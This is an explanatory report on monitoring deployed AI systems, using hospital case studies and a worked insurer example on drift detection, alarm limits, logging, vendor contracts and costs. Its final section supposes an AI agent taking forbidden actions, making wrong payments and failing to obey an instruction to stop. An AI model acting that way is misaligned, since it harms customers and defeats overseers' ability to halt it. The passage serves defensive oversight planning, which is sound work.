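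Critics object that flexible rules allow monitoring that can detect very little. Dolin and colleagues describe current practice in medicine as manual, sporadic and reactive. Suppose the insurer checked 50 claims once a year and investigated if it found ten or more errors. It could truthfully report that it tests every year and has a written limit. The risk of a false alarm would be about 2.5%, but the test would have only a 21% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

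The two sides are closer than they may seem. Dolin and colleagues want tests with explicit error rates, so that others can check how reliable the method is, but they let users set the acceptable drop in performance for each device, which should depend on what matters clinically. They also argue that the FDA's guidelines on medical software already favour prospective, statistically valid monitoring.

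A rule could meet that demand by requiring each organisation to state the smallest fall it wants to detect, its chance of detecting that fall within a given time, and its false alarm rate. A regulator could then reject the insurer's yearly check of 50 claims without setting a minimum accuracy for all insurers. This would be better than a universal threshold or a bare duty to monitor, although it would favour organisations that can afford statisticians.

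Stated error rates can also be wrong. Dolin and colleagues' tests assume that cases are independent. Claims from the same storm are related, so the true rate of false alarms may be higher than the organisation states. A regulator that asks for error rates should also ask how often the test raised an alarm when the system was working normally.

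## What should a monitoring and sustainment plan contain?

Most of these rules leave the design of monitoring to each organisation, so a lot depends on what its plan contains. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework used at Stanford Health Care. Its plans specify what staff measure, when they review the results, who must act when a measure changes, and what that person does. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, written for boards that approve research on people, has a similar list and adds a plan for taking the system out of use.

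Many organisations monitor far less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

One way to judge a plan is to give it to a competent colleague who has never worked on the system. That person should be able to run the next wave of tests and know what to do about a bad result.

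### Scope, measures and baseline

The plan begins with the system's intended use and the conditions under which the test results hold. For example, an insurer could write "sorts private motor and home claims under the policy terms of 1 January, using repair estimates without tax" instead of "sorts insurance claims", which is too vague. Staff can check each of these conditions, and they know the old results no longer apply if the terms change or a garage starts including tax in its estimates.

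The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, found such a condition only after a model had begun to fail. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself, which together run over 10,000 times a week. One outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans. During 2024 it failed to produce any output more and more often, and specialists then had to draw the outline from scratch. The median case took 44 minutes without the model's outline and 19 minutes with it.

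Each failure looked different in the error reports, but the annual review showed that they came from large images and thin slices, which the hospital's new scanners often produced. The team then stopped sending the model any images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. Software can enforce these limits because they are numerical.

**Measures.** Keyes and colleagues divide measures into system integrity (whether the system runs and receives its data), performance, and impact (whether it still benefits anyone). A plan that covers only performance can miss a serious fault. For example, if a software change stopped home claims from reaching the insurer's sorting model, the hand-checked sample would contain only motor claims. Measured accuracy would rise from 90% to 93% while 300 claims a day went unsorted.

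At Mayo, weekly counts exposed two faults of this kind. One algorithm's count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer recognised them. The other algorithm's count fell to zero after a change in the technical architecture. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

Mayo also tracks how often radiologists formally accept or reject results, because a count of runs doesn't show whether anyone uses the results. An unexpected peak one week came from a new user who was accepting results from the wrong algorithm, which mattered because accepted results can enter the patient's record.

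A long list of measures is hard to maintain. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how the university's health system began with a small set of feasible measures for immediate priorities such as safety and workflow. The health system first tried this approach on an AI tool that writes clinical notes.

The **baseline** entry should give the score, the number of cases, the dates, the system version and the place of use. Without these details, staff tend to compare the system with whatever figure is available. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a physician at a large health system describes checking a tool "at some time point down the road" against its originally published performance, which may come from a different hospital.

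### Scorers, schedule and detection

The plan should name the written scoring rules, the reviewers and the exact version of any model judge. Without these, a later team can't tell whether the system or the scoring changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that a reference set of old outputs can't show whether the judge is still reliable on current ones, so people need to review new cases too. If the judge blocks outputs before anyone sees them, reviewers should sample the blocked outputs as well as the approved ones.

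*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) combines scheduled weekly or monthly reviews with reviews triggered by incidents, sudden shifts and updates. An event can trigger a review only if the monitoring team hears about it. The technologists who changed the scan descriptions at Mayo probably had no reason to think an algorithm depended on those descriptions. The insurer's plan should therefore list who must notify the monitoring team of which events. For example, the underwriting department must announce new policy terms ten working days ahead, so that reviewers can devote more of their daily checks to the affected claims.

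The entries for sample size and detection method should give the figures that a regulator could ask for: the smallest drop in performance the test should detect, the chance of detecting it, the expected delay before detection and the false-alarm rate. Without these figures, a year without alarms may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a drop.

### Limits and the people who decide

The plan needs the two limits described earlier, one for unusual results and one for harm. Yousef and colleagues recommend similar warning and stop limits, and suspending the system when safety is at risk. The plan should specify the sample each limit applies to. For example, the insurer's stop limit could be 85% accuracy on the latest 700 hand-checked claims. A sample of that size will almost never fall below the limit if true accuracy is still 90%, but it will about 84% of the time if true accuracy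 is 83.6%, as under the new water-leak terms.

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes a full set of thresholds. A population stability index (PSI) above 0.1 calls for investigation, and one above 0.2 triggers retraining. A fall of more than 5% in AUC calls for a review. Staff investigate after a yellow alert, recalibrate after an orange one and roll back after a red one.

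The PSI rule would not suit the insurer. It would trigger retraining in the storm season, when accuracy stays above 85%, and miss the harmful change in the water-leak terms. Al-Horani and Tadesse also include a human review before the final decision and tell institutions to adjust the numbers. The insurer should keep the human review and treat a high PSI only as a reason to check accuracy.

They also suggest combining several measures into one weighted score to avoid false alarms, but good results on most measures could then hide one dangerous failure. In Yousef and colleagues' scorecard for introducing AI, a high score in one area can't make up for a laboratory failing a critical requirement. The same rule should apply to stop limits.

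**The plan should name one person who may act on a finding, and a deputy.** It should also state what they may do without further approval and set a deadline. Rao and colleagues report that participants in a NIST workshop asked who may act on a finding, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. This brings together the necessary knowledge, but one of the three should have the final say, or each may wait for the others.

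Deadlines for responding to an alarm matter as much as fast detection. CUSUM takes just under five days to detect the effect of the new water-leak terms, and the system missorts about 300 extra claims in that time. If the manager then waits a week for a committee to meet, the system missorts another 448.

### Changes, fallback, records and incidents

The change log should cover everything that can affect results, including policy terms, data feeds, prompts and retrieved documents. For each change, staff should record the time, the reason and who approved it. The plan should also require each model to be pinned to a dated version where the provider allows this. If the insurer instead uses an alias that the provider can point to a newer version, it may be unable to tell which version wrote a disputed letter.

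Rollback means returning to an earlier version, and fallback means working without the system. Both need rehearsal, because an old version may no longer work with current software. The US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit, on the Tradewind AI website, calls for teams to plan how they would deactivate or roll back a system and to consider whether an update would cause risky downtime.

Fallback also needs enough people. The insurer's system normally pays 600 of its 1,000 daily claims immediately. If it stopped completely and staff needed 15 minutes for each of those claims, they would have 150 more hours of work a day, enough for about 20 people. Sending only the water-leak claims to staff would add 72 claims and 18 hours a day. The plan should describe partial stops by kind of claim, because managers may ignore a stop limit if they don't have enough staff to handle the extra claims.

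Staff can also lose the skill to do the work themselves. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI.

**Records.** The insurer should keep each input, output, version and score for 15 months, which is how long a full yearly comparison takes. Participants in the NIST workshops reported difficulties with logging across distributed infrastructure. For a single letter, for example, the prompt may be in one log, the retrieved policy terms in a second and the model version in a third. If all three entries carry the same reference number, staff can reconstruct what happened.

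Logs also create privacy risks. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and activity details can help identify a user even when a record contains no name. The plan should state who may read the logs and when the insurer deletes personal details.

**Incidents.** Participants were also unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. The insurer needs one address for both, a definition of a serious incident, and a person who decides within a day whether the law requires a report. Mayo's staff report errors as tickets, which the software ranks by severity. IT staff then look for the cause, and the person who reported the problem hears when it is solved. The defence toolkit also records near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed.

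### Who can monitor what

When several organisations supply a system, none of them sees all of it. Suppose one company develops the language model that writes the insurer's letters, and a second company sells the letter software built on it:

| Organisation | What it can observe | What it usually can't observe | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model versions, servers, total traffic | Whether a letter is right for a claim | Test the model and announce changes |
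| Software vendor | Prompts, retrieval and errors across its customers | Final outcomes of claims | Test each release and pass on notices |
| Insurer | Claims, letters, complaints, outcomes, policy terms | The model's internals and server faults | Score real cases and decide on use |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which developers track drift and stability while adopting organisations check whether the product is safe in their work. But a developer can't detect drift caused by the customer's own decisions. Only the insurer knows that its water-leak terms have changed, so it has to monitor for concept drift itself.

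Deployers also need to share information with developers. Rao and colleagues cite a review of transparency among model developers, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless the deployer monitors use and shares what it finds. The American Medical Association (AMA) advises health organisations to set up a way to report concerns to developers. Privacy promises and trade secrets can obstruct this sharing.

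*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends allocating monitoring duties in procurement, when the customer still has some bargaining power. The insurer's contract with its software vendor should require:

- 90 days' notice before a version changes or disappears, and immediate notice of urgent security fixes;
- access to the old and new versions side by side during that period;
- the exact version and time with every response;
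- prompt reports of faults, including which requests they affected;
- a ban on training with the insurer's test cases;
- an export of all logs when the contract ends.

The notice period must be long enough to test the new version and adapt to it. If the insurer needs two weeks to score the new version, four to change the prompts and two to test again, it needs at least eight weeks' notice. A small customer may not get such terms from a large model developer, but it can ask the software vendor for them or choose an openly available model that it can store itself.

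### What sustainment costs

Sustainment is the work, staff, money and data that keep a system fit for use until it is retired. In the NIST workshops, several participants named the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" as a barrier. Others mentioned shortages of qualified people and good data with known correct answers. Rao and colleagues did not measure monitoring costs, and published figures are scarce.

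The available figures suggest that staff time is a large part of the cost. At Stanford, auditing two models for reliability took eight to ten months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*. The interviewing firm described earlier paid its reviewers $7,806 a month for one agent. UW Health, a US health system, reviews its AI every week and tracks how much staff use their licences, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*. The paper warns that if hospitals treat such work as general IT overhead, they may not notice that it takes staff away from other services.

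For the insurer, suppose that checking a claim costs $4 and scoring a letter costs $5. A year's budget could be:

| Item | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Daily hand checks | 18,250 claims | $73,000 |
| Second reviewer for one claim in ten | 1,825 claims | $7,300 |
| Routine letter waves | 400 letters every seven weeks | $14,900 |
| Tests of two updates to the letter model | 600 anchor letters each | $6,000 |
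| Replacing a quarter of both anchor sets | 100 claims and 50 letters, two reviewers each | $1,300 |
| Analyst | Half-time | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$152,500** |

The total cost is about 42 cents per claim. Human scoring accounts for two-thirds of that. An hourly probe of the letter model costs only a few dollars a year, so buying cheaper monitoring software would save little.

Halving the daily checks would save $36,500 a year, but CUSUM would then take 13 days instead of 6.5 to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. The system would missort 327 more claims before the alarm. With one such fall a year, halving the checks would save money overall only if each missorted claim costs less than about $112. The insurer would also have less evidence about each kind of claim.

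Yousef and colleagues list other recurring costs, including software licences, secure computing, storage, cybersecurity, training and revalidation. Responding to the system's warnings also takes staff time. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients*, which models a tool not yet in use, assumes that sorting alerts and advising patients would take a quarter of a nurse's working time. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI that improves care would be viable if it also raised costs by a hypothetical 20%. A budget should compare the full cost of a system with its benefit.

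### Keeping the plan current

Changes around the model, as well as updates to it, can be reasons to test it again and renew the baseline. Yousef and colleagues recommend that staff assess changes such as new scanners or a different workflow, and revalidate the system where necessary.

**Staff.** At least two people should know how to run each test, or monitoring may end when one of them leaves. Large organisations also have to coordinate teams in different places. Vanderbilt University (2025) describes how its medical centre worked with users to design a monitoring system with overview dashboards and a page for each model. The designers found it difficult to help teams spread across the health system track and respond to problems.

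**Review of the plan.** Once a year, the insurer should check whether its monitoring has worked as planned. With the settings in the table below, its two detectors for claims should raise fewer than three false alarms a year on average. Eight in a year would be very unlikely by chance, so either the baseline is wrong or related claims are arriving in clusters. Staff should also run the detectors on a copy of the data with extra errors and check that an alarm reaches the right person, because a lack of alarms can also mean that a detector is disconnected. If users notice an incident before the monitors detect it, the insurer has a reason to change the measures.

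**Retirement.** Under the defence toolkit, teams should set retirement conditions in advance and plan what happens to the hardware, software and data. Without these conditions, a system can stay in use simply because nobody is responsible for retiring it. When Mayo's prostate algorithm stopped receiving images, the team learned that another model already did similar work. The team retired the algorithm instead of repairing it, which freed computing equipment and avoided confusion between the two.

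### The insurer's completed plan

The insurer could fill in its plan like this, using the sample sizes and CUSUM values from earlier sections. The limits for letters and the deadlines are new choices for the example.

| Part | Claims sorting | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Private motor and home claims; current policy terms; estimates without tax | Letters about those claims, based on current policy documents |
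| Measures | Accuracy overall and by kind; wrong payments; claims sorted per day; days until payment | Letters with all required facts; letters produced per day; complaints |
| Baseline | 90% (motor 93%, home 83%), from 4,500 hand checks in the first 90 days | 92.5%, from ten runs of 200 anchor letters |
| Scorers | Two reviewers, written rules; both score 5 of each day's 50 claims | Two reviewers, list of required facts; both score 40 letters per wave |
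| Schedule | Hand checks daily; 400 anchor claims nightly; comparison every two weeks; deeper review yearly | Probe hourly; live wave every seven weeks; deeper review yearly |
| Event triggers | Release, new policy terms, new data feed, new site, incident | Vendor update, new prompt or documents, confirmed probe alarm, incident |
| Sample size | About 700 claims per comparison, more than the 316 needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85% | 400 live letters; 200 anchor letters, run three times |
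| Detection | CUSUM for errors rising from 10% to 15%, threshold 5; daily chart with an alarm at 12 errors in 50 | Five border prompts, three times each, repeated before an alarm |
| Delay and false alarms | CUSUM: 327 claims (6.5 days); false alarm every 261 days, or every 142 days with the chart | Probe: about nine chance signals a year, almost none after repetition |
| Warning limit | An alarm from either method | Anchor average below 90.8%, or live wave below 88.5% |
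| Stop limit | Below 85% in the latest 700 checks | Live wave below 87.5% |
| Who decides | Head of claims or named deputy: diagnosis begins within one working day of a warning; restriction within 24 hours of a stop | Head of customer service or named deputy; same deadlines |
| Changes | Log of model, code, data feeds and terms; ten working days' notice from underwriting | Dated model version; log of prompts and documents; 90 days' notice from vendor |
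| Rollback and fallback | Previous version within one day; staff take over the affected kind of claim | Previous version while available; otherwise standard letters that staff complete |
| Records | Inputs, outputs, versions and scores for 15 months; restricted access | Same, with one reference number across all logs |
| Incidents | Report to the risk officer the same day; include near misses | Same, with a copy to the vendor |
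| Upkeep | Replace 100 anchor claims a year; practise a fallback every six months | Replace 50 anchor letters a year; practise a rollback every six months |
| Retirement | Three stops in a year, or costs above benefits; wait 60 days for the last outcomes | No acceptable version available, or costs above benefits |

Until day 90, the insurer uses a provisional baseline from pre-release tests on live claims. The head of claims can also act before accuracy reaches the stop limit. For example, if the system gets nine of ten water-leak claims wrong on the first day of the new terms, the head of claims has no reason to wait for 700 checks.

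### A low-risk tool and an agent

Suppose the insurer also has a tool that suggests keywords for filing internal documents, and staff correct bad suggestions in seconds. The plan can fit on half a page. It needs one owner, a monthly count of corrections and 50 scored cases every three months. A sample that small can reveal only a major failure, but that is enough when errors do little harm. The owner switches the tool off when staff no longer find it useful.

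The intended use needs the most attention in this short plan. If staff begin to use the keywords to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, an error can harm a customer and the tool needs a full plan. The yearly review should therefore include asking staff what they actually use the tool for.

An agent that can read the claims database, write to customers and issue payments needs a fuller plan than a system that only sorts claims. The plan should list every system the agent can access and what it may do there. It should also limit the damage the agent can do before anyone notices a fault. If the agent can pay out $10,000 a day and a fault can go unnoticed for two weeks, it could wrongly pay up to $140,000. The insurer can lower the daily limit or require staff to approve large payments. The fallback also needs a procedure for correcting completed actions, because going back to an old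 version doesn't recover money or recall letters.

Besides testing accuracy on separate claims, the insurer should put such an agent through endurance runs of at least two weeks, compare it with a frozen copy, and search every log for forbidden actions. Staff should also rehearse cutting off the agent's access from outside, since a faulty agent may not follow an instruction to stop.

Complete logs are harder to obtain when several agents work together. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. The log should therefore record the time, the agent's identity and the claim number for each action, so that staff can reconstruct the order of events.

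*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent inside a hospital's electronic records. Its monitoring system combines controlled experiments, checks against a scoring guide, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The paper notes that working examples are rare and argues that developers should design such tools from the start so that others can oversee them. The insurer should therefore build the payment limits and the external stop before it connects the agent to the payment system. If the agent later gains permission to do something new, the insurer should test it as it would a new release, because earlier waves provide no evidence about how the agent uses that permission.
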